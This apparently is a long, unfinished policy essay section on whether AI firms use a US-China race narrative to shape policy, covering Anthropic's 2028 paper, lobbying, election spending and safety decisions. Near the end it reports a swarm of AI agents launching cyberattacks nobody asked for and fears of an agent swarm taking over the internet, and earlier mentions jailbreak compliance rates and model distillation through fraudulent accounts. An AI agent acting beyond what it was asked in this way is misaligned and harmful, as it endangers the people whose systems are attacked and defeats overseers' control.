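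The best-known contract figures are upper limits, not the amounts the government has paid. In August 2025 the army announced an agreement with Palantir that lets it spend up to $10 billion over a period of up to ten years. The agreement replaced dozens of existing contracts, so some of the $10 billion is business that Palantir already had. Scale's 2022 agreement let defence offices place orders as they needed them, up to a total of $249 million.

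Wang's testimony about China's AI spending can't have won Scale its agreement, because he gave it in July 2023, about a year and a half after the deal. It may have helped Scale win later work. The Pentagon also had its own reasons for wanting these suppliers. In 2019 Defence Secretary Mark Esper was already citing China's ambitions to urge technology companies to work with the military. The Truman administration had pursued the aircraft makers in much the same way.

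### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, makes a much fuller case for staying ahead of China. The company expects AI with the abilities of "a country of geniuses in a data center" by 2028. It estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead of China's, and argues that the lead would be longer if Chinese laboratories didn't get round American restrictions in two ways. They use advanced American chips that are smuggled into China or rented from data centres abroad. They also practise distillation, which means training their models on the answers of stronger ones, and collect those answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic thinks the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington stopped both.

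In the first scenario, Washington acts. An American laboratory makes a breakthrough in 2028 that China doesn't match until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to set rules for AI. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China compensates by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad.

Anthropic's case rests mainly on computing power. It cites a forecast that Huawei's chips will provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also quotes Chinese executives who say that a shortage of American chips holds them back, but suggests that Chinese officials who call the controls futile are trying to influence Washington. An executive who wanted Washington to lift the controls would do better to say that they don't work, so there is a reason to treat the two claims differently, even though doing so may look like one of Kaufmann's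 double standards.

Anthropic also argues that a close race would be dangerous in itself, because firms would release models with less testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. In American government tests using a common jailbreak, a version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Supporters of racing need evidence like this that the rival is less careful.

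The argument is weaker on how long the lead would be and what the United States would do with it. Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at 12 to 24 months. It asks the government for three things:

1. Tighter controls on smuggled chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking tools, with more money for enforcement.
2. Action against distillation, such as a law making clear that it is illegal to copy models in this way, and help for American laboratories to share information about it.
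3. Promotion of American AI abroad.

None of these requests would make American laboratories use a longer lead for testing, which the formal models assume they will do. Anthropic puts its proposals on catastrophic risks in a separate Advanced AI Framework. The November 2026 licensing rule for foreign data centres met part of the first request.

In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, challenged seven of Anthropic's assumptions. His most important objection concerns how quickly countries adopt new technology. Anthropic says a government could field a new military capability in weeks. Ding studied more than ten earlier technologies with many uses and found that they took far longer to spread. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics.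 If AI needs ten years or more to affect national power, a temporary lead is worth less, and the risk that controls will push China to build an independent chip industry matters more. Ding accepts that AI might spread faster if it speeds up its own development, but a reader commenting on the article thought he took this possibility too lightly.

Ding also mocks Anthropic's dates. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and Ding treats Anthropic's 2028 date as a postponement. This is unfair, because AI that arrives in 2027 will also have arrived by 2028, and models have improved very quickly since Amodei wrote. Ding is more persuasive when he questions whether China would be better than the United States at putting AI to use, since Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. He also doubts that the world divides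 neatly into American and Chinese AI. The American start-up Perplexity, for example, offers its subscribers a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead would improve safety, and he quotes Armstrong and colleagues in support. But the passage he quotes is about adding more teams to a race, and in their model a longer lead makes the leader more careful. His stronger argument is that tighter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety, a drawback he thinks Anthropic should acknowledge.

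He adds that many of the people best qualified to criticise the paper, including former Biden administration officials who shaped AI policy, now work for Anthropic or hope to. If he is right, the government will find it harder to get a second opinion from experts with no stake in the answer.

Anthropic would lose little from any of its three requests. It doesn't sell chips or offer its models in China, so tighter controls would hurt Nvidia and Chinese laboratories instead, and might make it easier for Anthropic to buy chips. Action against distillation would protect it from cheap imitators, but overly broad rules could also hurt other American developers. Ding says the researcher Nathan Lambert has demonstrated this danger.

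Anthropic's earlier proposals for compulsory testing and stricter security standards are different because they would also apply to Anthropic. The rules could still strengthen its position. It already tests its models, so the extra cost would be small, and a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small competitor's revenue. If testing a model cost $10 million, a firm with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a firm with $100 million would spend 10%.

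### How to tell whether a firm means it

A request that suits a firm's interests is weak evidence of what the firm believes. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a supplier sincerely fears China. A sincere supplier and a cynical one would both ask for cheaper electricity, so the official's estimate should stay at 50% after such a request. But suppose 60% of sincere suppliers would support a costly safety rule, and only 20% of cynical ones would. If the supplier supports the rule, the official should raise the estimate to 75%.

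People's beliefs about AI also tend to align with their financial interests, as Aschenbrenner's hedge fund illustrates. According to Transformer, researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic. Their worries therefore predate the company, which now profits when officials share them.

A position is better evidence when it works against the seller's own interests, as long as it doesn't hurt rivals more. In its March 2025 comment, Anthropic disclosed that its newest model had become better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development. The disclosure gave officials a reason to regulate the company, though it also advertised how capable the model was. In April 2026 Anthropic gave up some sales by limiting the release of Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own, to selected partners. It has also kept asking for tighter chip controls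 under an administration whose AI adviser, David Sacks, preferred Chinese AI systems to run on American chips. The AI executives who called for a slowdown in September 2026 could lose far more than this if they got one, but each would lose less if it applied to everyone.

Private statements are useful only if the speaker isn't trying to sell something to the listener. Altman made his 2017 claim in private, but he was asking for money. The American air force exaggerated in secret estimates as well as in public. Internal emails, board papers and research plans would reveal more. If a firm told Washington that China was six months behind while its own plans assumed two years, that would be strong evidence of bad faith. Outsiders rarely see such documents except through lawsuits, leaks or subpoenas.

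A third kind of evidence is a message that changes when a firm's interests do. In 2016, when Facebook was courting the Chinese government, Mark Zuckerberg went for a jog around Tiananmen Square. In 2018, testifying to senators after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that limits on American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind its Chinese competitors. In August 2026 he was still calling on the United States to compete with China, according to AFP's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026). The change between 2016 and 2018 suited his company, but China also published its national AI plan between those years, so he may have been responding to events.

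Amodei has been more consistent. He argued in 2024 that democracies should restrict their rivals' access to chips, and he has kept arguing this under two very different administrations. But Anthropic's interests on this question haven't changed either. It would be a harder test of his consistency if Anthropic wanted to sell to a country that the chip controls apply to.

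## Lobbying, advertising and public opinion

The firms' filings and testimony show what they asked for, but not where the race narrative came from or whether the firms persuaded anyone of it. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Hashim and Snell address both questions in *When the Chips are Down*, a 2026 paper on how the American technology industry has used the idea of a race with China. Liu drew on the paper for much of Transformer's article about Silicon Valley and Washington.

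### How the argument changed after 2017

Liu's main finding is that technology companies have used the race to promote a wide range of policies, from chip controls and military contracts to lighter regulation. The evidence consists of advertisements, white papers, testimony, policy submissions and officials' careers.

The story of a national AI race starts with China's 2017 AI plan. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that compared the contest to the space race. From 2018, companies such as Facebook cited the race with China to argue against regulation, while Palantir and Scale AI cited it to ask for a larger military AI budget. President Biden's advisers came to fear that the first country to build human-level AI would gain a permanent advantage, so they restricted China's access to chips to slow its progress. President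 Trump's advisers kept the idea of a race but redefined winning as getting the world to use American technology.

The same premise therefore supported two very different successive chip policies. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government determined to race wouldn't have let Nvidia ship H200 chips to China. The race narrative alone can't explain the change of policy, which depended more on who was in the White House and what they thought winning meant.

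Companies have used the race argument most visibly in campaigns against particular rules. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China "surge ahead". Lawfare quoted a trade association's leader and a technology lobbyist making much the same argument for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI.

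Liu acknowledges that some people who warn about China sincerely believe what they say and have legitimate concerns. Several Chinese chief executives have said they want to build human-level AI, and China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring ways to develop it, though cautiously.

This history gives better evidence of how companies used the argument than of whether they made Washington receptive to it. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Liu of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, companies had good reason to talk about China even if they had done nothing to create officials' fear of it.

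### What witnesses told senators

Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looked for industry influence in six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted passages by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American AI protects American values and interests. She calls the last of these "AI nationalism". The race narrative is one part of it.

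William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, asked senators to balance their concerns about security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who runs the start-up DeepMedia, warned them not to copy China's state-driven approach to regulation. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party.

Leach argues that senators took up this theme after industry witnesses had laid it out, but in these examples Coons spoke at the first hearing, before Dally testified at the third and Gupta at the fifth. The industry witnesses she quotes from the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery of IBM, were talking about protecting innovation and small companies. Coons could still have heard the argument from a company in private or read it in a newspaper.

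She also writes that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, but her own table lists only eight of the 21 under industry alone. Three more, Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio and Margaret Mitchell, are listed under both industry and research, and all three are prominent critics of how companies develop AI. The study uses representative quotations instead of counts, so it can't show whether industry witnesses mentioned China more often than the others did.

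Interviews can cover private conversations that hearings miss. For a 2024 paper on how companies might capture AI policymaking, Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen described agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials work on, and 13 described direct advocacy. The interviews give experts' opinions about how influence works and weren't specifically about China. But a successful race narrative would set the agenda. Once officials are asking how to beat China, a supplier has less need to argue against any particular safety rule.

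### Officials, advisers and foundations

He and Heeks offer a rival, state-led explanation. They conclude that the idea of an "AI cold war" came largely from officials and policy commentators who regard AI as vital to national security. Scholars call this securitisation, in which officials present something as a threat so serious that it justifies exceptional measures. AI is easy to present this way because the same systems can have civilian and military uses.

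The first Trump administration had already named China a strategic competitor in 2017. He and Heeks trace the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 article in *Wired*. That article attributed the idea to an essay on AI by the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and a White House meeting that followed. Neither Kissinger nor the White House was selling AI. In China, according to research that He and Heeks cite, the central government itself presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies and the public, so a state can evidently reach this view without American-style lobbying.

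The method He and Heeks used favours this conclusion to some extent. They found their academic sources by searching two databases for "AI cold war", and added policy documents mainly from government agencies, congressional commissions and think tanks. Government strategies will show officials talking about security, whereas a collection of company advertisements would show companies talking about China. The review summarises what scholars have argued and doesn't trace who persuaded whom.

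The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, compiled a timeline of firms citing an AI arms race to resist rules on competition, privacy and algorithms. Other scholars are more tentative. Bryson and Malikova, for example, only ask whether some talk of an AI cold war is meant to disrupt regulation.

Eric Schmidt's case fits both explanations. The former Google chief executive chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up. In 2021 the commission warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. Liu describes the commission as full of industry insiders, and some observers cited by He and Heeks accuse Schmidt of pursuing investments in China's AI industry while warning about it. But Congress had asked for the advice and had chosen to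 get it from people in the industry.

Advisers with nothing to sell also played a large part in the chip controls of October 2022, the policy that hurt Nvidia most. Liu, relying on a *Wired* report, traces the controls to several people who had overlapped at the White House science office and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. They included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, and Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, who became White House technology advisers. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, gave money to the centre, to RAND and to a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies.

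These organisations didn't earn more when Washington feared China, at least not in the way a chip company might. But they had strong views about AI, as Team B's members had about the Soviet Union. The same foundation had also supported OpenAI.

Biden's farewell address in January 2025 suggests that a president can distrust AI suppliers and still accept the idea of a national AI race. He warned of a "tech-industrial complex", deliberately echoing Eisenhower. In the same speech, as Abiri notes, he said that America, not China, must lead the world in developing AI. Senior Democrats in Congress, including Chuck Schumer and Maria Cantwell, have also talked about falling behind China or needing to beat it.

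Ó hÉigeartaigh has argued that the strongest version of the narrative, in which China is racing to build superintelligence and dominate the world, comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors", a phrase that covers officials and researchers as well as companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the criticism that many prominent promoters of the race stand to benefit from it, and that the real race is mostly between American companies. Even if both claims are right, officials could have worried about China first, and companies could then have amplified that worry and attached their own requests to it.

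### Lobbying and election money

In 2025, large technology and AI companies spent more than $100 million on lobbying for the first time. Meta spent $26.3 million, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which cites Bloomberg. Amazon spent $17.9 million, Google's parent Alphabet $13.1 million and Microsoft $9.4 million. Nvidia spent $4.9 million, seven times as much as in 2024.

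These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, so much of what Meta and Amazon spent may have had nothing to do with AI or China. The totals are also a poor guide to a company's access to officials. Nvidia spent $4.9 million, which it earns in revenue in about 12 minutes, yet its chief executive could meet the president.

Firms and their executives put much more money into elections. American super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, but they must name their donors. Nonprofit advocacy groups don't have to name theirs, and according to NOTUS, they can run advertisements about a candidate's record on AI without the disclosures super PACs must make, provided they avoid phrases such as "vote for".

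The table lists the main groups. Its figures come from three 2026 Axios reports (*AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* and *The AI influence network's power players*), Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) and Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

| Group | Known backers | Money | Aim |
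|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and affiliates | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Over $140 million raised by April 2026, by its own account | Light national rules that override state laws |
| Build American AI, its nonprofit arm | Undisclosed | About $50 million in hand in August 2026 | Advertising on issues, including data centres |
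| Meta's committees | Meta | $110 million, plus tens of millions pledged in California | Opposing state AI bills, electing friendly candidates |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei ($1 million) | About $15 million spent on one primary | Stronger safeguards |

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Sledge reports that Anthropic's donations were made on the condition that the nonprofit not spend them on elections. Such a condition limits election spending less than it seems to, because the gift can free other donors' money for campaigning.

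Industry totals vary with what people count. *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026), by the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, found that 17 committees had raised over $237 million by 12 June. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle. The second figure is lower partly because committees don't always spend the money they raise, and because Meta's committees concentrate on state politics.

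Leading the Future has also announced more money than it has reported in its filings. Late in the campaign, Citation Needed, which tracks the official records, reported that the group's super PACs had raised $80.8 million and spent $37.3 million on races. The group's nonprofit could account for much of the difference between the announcements and the filings, but outsiders can't check.

Most of this advertising probably did little to spread the race narrative. According to the news aggregator Particle News, the committees' advertisements in the primaries largely left out AI and focused on immigration, Donald Trump and health care. A super PAC that wants a friendly candidate to win has no reason to campaign on China if voters care more about their insurance premiums.

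The race appears more often in issue advertising. Build American AI is campaigning in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin for the country to build the data centres it needs to lead the world in AI. Lawfare quotes the line "we can't let China get the upper hand" from advertisements supporting the ban on state regulation. Political groups run similar campaigns. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, started a $100 million effort to promote Trump's AI agenda, which includes surpassing China (MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda*). The America First Policy Institute (2025), a think tank allied with Trump, announced a $10 million initiative called "Winning the AI Race".

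### What the money bought in 2026

By Sledge's count, Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law and was running for Congress. Stan puts the spending on Bores slightly higher, at more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him and about $15 million from Public First in his favour. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

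The industry then became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of the committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its largest sum on a competitive race, supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate election, but she lost. Her Democratic opponent had called her "Data Center Darline". Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Chow (2026) found in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centres had helped the Democrats win control of Congress.

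Wins and losses are a crude measure. Most of the Republicans either side backed in the closest races lost, but this was a good year for Democrats. Committees can also improve their record by giving to candidates who are certain to win, and Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. Those gifts may be meant to buy goodwill from people who will be in Congress anyway.

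The money may have its greatest effect on politicians it never targets. Sledge describes the AI committees as modelled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that raised a large fund to punish opponents and reward allies. A state legislator who reads about the $8.1 million spent against Bores might quietly abandon an AI bill. The super PAC would then have succeeded without spending anything on that legislator, and no election record would show it. Lasher's victory might instead persuade the same legislator that supporting AI safety would not hurt them politically. Nobody has measured which lesson politicians drew.

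### Safety, speed and the voters

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group founded by Schmidt to help America compete with China, so the sponsor had no obvious reason to want this result. But the question combined AI safety with data security, which may have made the rules more popular, and it didn't mention China.

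In a 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, three-quarters of Democrats and the same share of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The wording favored the careful option by describing it as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so respondents who feared China could have chosen it for that reason.

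In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested how arguments about an AI race affect public opinion. To separate the effect of each argument from what people already thought, they randomly assigned respondents to read a nationalist message about staying ahead of China, a warning about the dangers of an arms race, a message about common humanity, or no message. They then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China. The nationalist message changed answers very little. The warning about an arms race reduced support for more military investment.

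This is weak evidence that the race narrative fails to persuade. Everyone in the experiment, including the comparison group, had first read that an arms race was beginning, so the nationalist message may have added little. The survey also took place four years before ChatGPT and covered weapons spending, not safety rules for companies. In a closer test, researchers would tell only half the participants that China was six months behind, then ask all of them whether a developer should have to delay a model for safety tests.

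The 2026 elections provide a rougher test. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, despite the industry's argument that America needs them to win the AI race. The test is rougher because opponents tend to force a vote where they expect to succeed, and people living near a proposed data centre also have electricity bills and noise to consider. Even so, the race argument evidently wasn't strong enough to change many of these results.

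Officials may respond differently from voters, because many receive secret briefings about China and would take the blame if their country fell behind. A poll of the public can't show how officials weigh a supplier's warning.

### How to tell influence from agreement

Suppose a legislature has 200 members, half of whom already oppose AI regulation. Suppliers give money to 80 of those opponents and to 20 of the other members, and the money changes no votes. Members who took the money still vote against regulation 80% of the time, compared with 20% for those who didn't. This gap exists only because the suppliers gave mostly to members who already agreed with them, but it looks like strong evidence of influence.

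Language shared by politicians and AI firms is equally hard to interpret. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race* warns that differing state laws could make America lose its dominance in AI. OpenAI and the American Edge Project have made similar arguments. But Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee, was already worried about Chinese AI in 2016, before OpenAI had a product to protect. Politicians and firms may also take their wording from the same think tanks, or may have read the same announcement from Beijing.

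Unusual mistakes are better evidence of a supplier's influence than common phrases, because people are unlikely to make the same unusual mistake independently. If Wang's unsourced ten-to-one ratio for Chinese and American spending on putting AI to use began to appear in official speeches, it would probably have come from him. Researchers would still have to find out whether it changed a decision or was only quoted in support of one already made.

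In a 2016 study, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political group that was asking congressional offices to meet its members. They randomly varied whether the requests disclosed that the attendees were campaign donors. Senior officials were three to four times more likely to take part when the requests disclosed this. The experiment shows that money buys access, but it didn't measure later effects on policy.

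In a similar experiment, researchers could send officials the same briefing on China's progress under different names, such as Nvidia, a university and an intelligence agency, and then ask how much safety testing they would require. If officials gave less weight to the supplier's version, they would be acting like the wary buyer in the formal models. Researchers could also study the fellowships that place AI specialists in government offices, comparing offices that received a fellow with similar offices that applied and narrowly missed out, to see whether their positions on AI diverged.

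The best evidence of a supplier's influence on a single decision would be a dated record of what officials knew and intended before the supplier approached them, and what they did afterwards. The notes on Lanphier's visit to the CIA made this comparison possible for one case in 1958. In AI policy, such records would have to include meetings with advisers and officials' own intelligence, because a supplier who arrives just before a decision may only be repeating what officials have already heard elsewhere.

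## Policy decisions that set safety against the race

Several decisions since 2024 to weaken or reject an AI safety measure have left enough evidence to compare what officials said about China with their other reasons. However, no public record of an AI policy decision is as detailed as the notes on Lanphier's visit to the CIA.

### California's SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report serious incidents within 72 hours. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as mass deaths or damage of $500 million or more, and the state's attorney general could have sued those who didn't.

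OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, and China was one of their arguments, most openly on the website that Andreessen Horowitz paid for. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that AI mattered too much to American competitiveness and national security for states to regulate frontier models, and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. The opposition went beyond the large suppliers. Nancy Pelosi called the bill ill informed. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who was running an AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, feared that it would hurt academic research and open models. The model sellers themselves were divided. Anthropic, after winning some amendments, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, supported it.

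Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His veto message doesn't mention China. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, not by how people use them, so it could miss dangerous smaller models and give the public a false sense of security. He also noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but this could reflect concern about losing companies to other states, such as Texas, as easily as to China.

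Exactly a year later Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It leaves out the vetoed bill's annual audits, shutdown requirement and liability for disasters. These differences explain his change of mind better than fear of China does. DeepSeek released R1 between the two decisions, which should have made the second bill harder to sign if that fear had caused the veto.

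### The fight over state laws

In 2025 many suppliers moved from fighting individual bills to asking Congress to stop the states from regulating AI. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The ban would have reached far beyond frontier models, to laws on deepfakes, hiring software and chatbots for children. Its supporters, led in the Senate by Ted Cruz, argued that 50 sets of rules would burden companies and that this would help China, though any such burden would exist without Chinese competition.

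The Senate removed the ban on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Forty state attorneys general had objected to it, as had 17 Republican governors, who wanted to protect their states' powers. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who often warns about China, abandoned a compromise with Cruz because she thought it left children and musicians exposed. Amodei had also criticised the ban in *The New York Times*. The opposition was weaker than the vote suggests, since Cruz voted for removal once he knew he had lost. Still, many senators who believed in the race evidently gave other concerns more weight.

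In November Trump tried again to block state AI laws, posting that China would easily catch up unless a single federal standard replaced them, but Congress left a ban out of the annual defence bill. On 11 December he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and later that month New York's governor signed the safety law that Alex Bores had co-written. The White House was still pushing back against state laws in May 2026, by then arguing that they could curb growth (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, Associated Press).

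### The order Trump put off in May 2026

In April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and outgoing Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting to warn them about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Concern about such models led officials to draft an executive order to strengthen the government's cyber defences and set up a voluntary review of frontier models. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) compares the draft with the version Trump eventually signed. Under the draft, developers could give the government access to a model up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Some officials had publicly likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves new medicines, but the draft explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing.

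Vice President JD Vance told reporters on 19 May that Trump wanted to win the AI race against every other country, and that the administration was also trying to protect people and "balance that safety against innovation". Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) gives a longer version of his remarks, in which he also praised AI for creating jobs and said the order "could have been a blocker".

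Vance and Trump said all this on the record, but the other explanations come from anonymous sources. Some of Nextgov's four sources said that several of the chief executives expected at the ceremony couldn't come. Lennett describes an overnight pressure campaign by Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, who reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes only that Trump's change of heart reportedly followed the calls.

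Trump quietly signed a revised order on 2 June. It keeps the draft's opening, which credits America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The main change Lennett identifies is a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. Absent guests could explain a postponement but not a shorter review period, so somebody probably objected to the draft's substance.

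The order kept the rest of the plan. The National Security Agency is to test models' hacking abilities with classified benchmarks and decide which models are powerful enough for the voluntary review. The Treasury is to lead a clearing house that finds software vulnerabilities and coordinates repairs. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried instead that officials would use the supposedly voluntary scheme to gain control over how companies develop AI. An official later said the administration had completed the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

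Government testers therefore lost up to 60 days with each model, and the signing was 12 days late. The loss is smaller if developers would have offered less than the full 90 days anyway, which the voluntary scheme allowed.

A 90-day review also probably would not have reduced the United States' lead by much. A laboratory can train its next model while the government tests the last one, so a review delays sales more than research. It might even slow Chinese developers a little, because they can't distil a model that nobody outside the government can use. The commercial disadvantage is clearer, since a company that joined the scheme could reach customers up to three months later than a competitor that stayed out. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that develop frontier models, so they had reason to dislike the draft whatever they thought about China.

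Trump's argument also differed from the ones behind the missile gap. He said that America was ahead, not that China was close, and he treated testing as a threat to that lead. In Armstrong's model of a race, a leader with a comfortable margin can take more precautions. If a narrow lead leaves no time for testing and a wide lead is too valuable to risk, no estimate of China's progress, however accurate, could favour testing. A supplier could benefit from this reasoning without exaggerating China's progress.

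If the reports of the calls are accurate, this is the clearest sign so far that suppliers changed an AI safety decision. Officials had a draft ready because of what they knew about Mythos, industry figures objected, and the president backed away within hours. But no public account shows that the callers talked about China, and Sacks's reported complaint was about people who worry too much about AI. Trump had also promised to undo President Biden's AI safety rules, and anything resembling government screening would have been awkward for him. Serena Booth, a Brown University computer scientist and former Senate adviser, told the Associated Press that rival factions within the administration caused the reversals. She thought testing was a reasonable idea but could still slow things down a good deal.

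### Amodei's call for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had launched cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in what became known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

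His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which doesn't limit its speed. Amodei also wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

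In *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, a French translation of Amodei's essay with commentary, Puel (2026) calls the essay a reversal. Puel recalls that in January Amodei had thought slowing AI down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed. Sam Altman and Musk quickly backed the new proposal. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that it "points towards the right path forward", and in an internal memo Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed more testing by outsiders. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* that Altman had also just called for American regulation and an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

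But Amodei hadn't given up the race narrative. In a passage quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), he agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party either to lose control of their systems or to be able to dominate democracies militarily. He concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

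Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety research before models reach critical levels of capability. In May, Anthropic estimated the American lead over China at several months or more. If the lead were nine months, democracies acting alone could slow down by that much at most. To get a year or two, they would need either the longer lead that Anthropic expects from stricter chip controls or an agreement with China.

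Exaggerating China's progress would reduce safety work. If officials believed that a nine-month US lead was only three months, they would give up six months of that work. Anthropic supplies some of the estimates that officials use, and it has reasons both to exaggerate and to understate China's progress, since a narrow lead strengthens the case for chip controls but weakens the case for pacing.

Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". A country might lead in benchmark scores, drones, factories or the number of people using AI, and Amodei doesn't explain how an advantage in models would become military domination. Bauschard also cites a warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were about to reach human-level AI. He is less fair when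 he accuses Amodei of assuming that AI will escape control everywhere except in China. In the passage he quotes, Amodei puts the risk of losing control first and raises military domination only in case China avoids that loss of control.

### Officials who kept invoking the race

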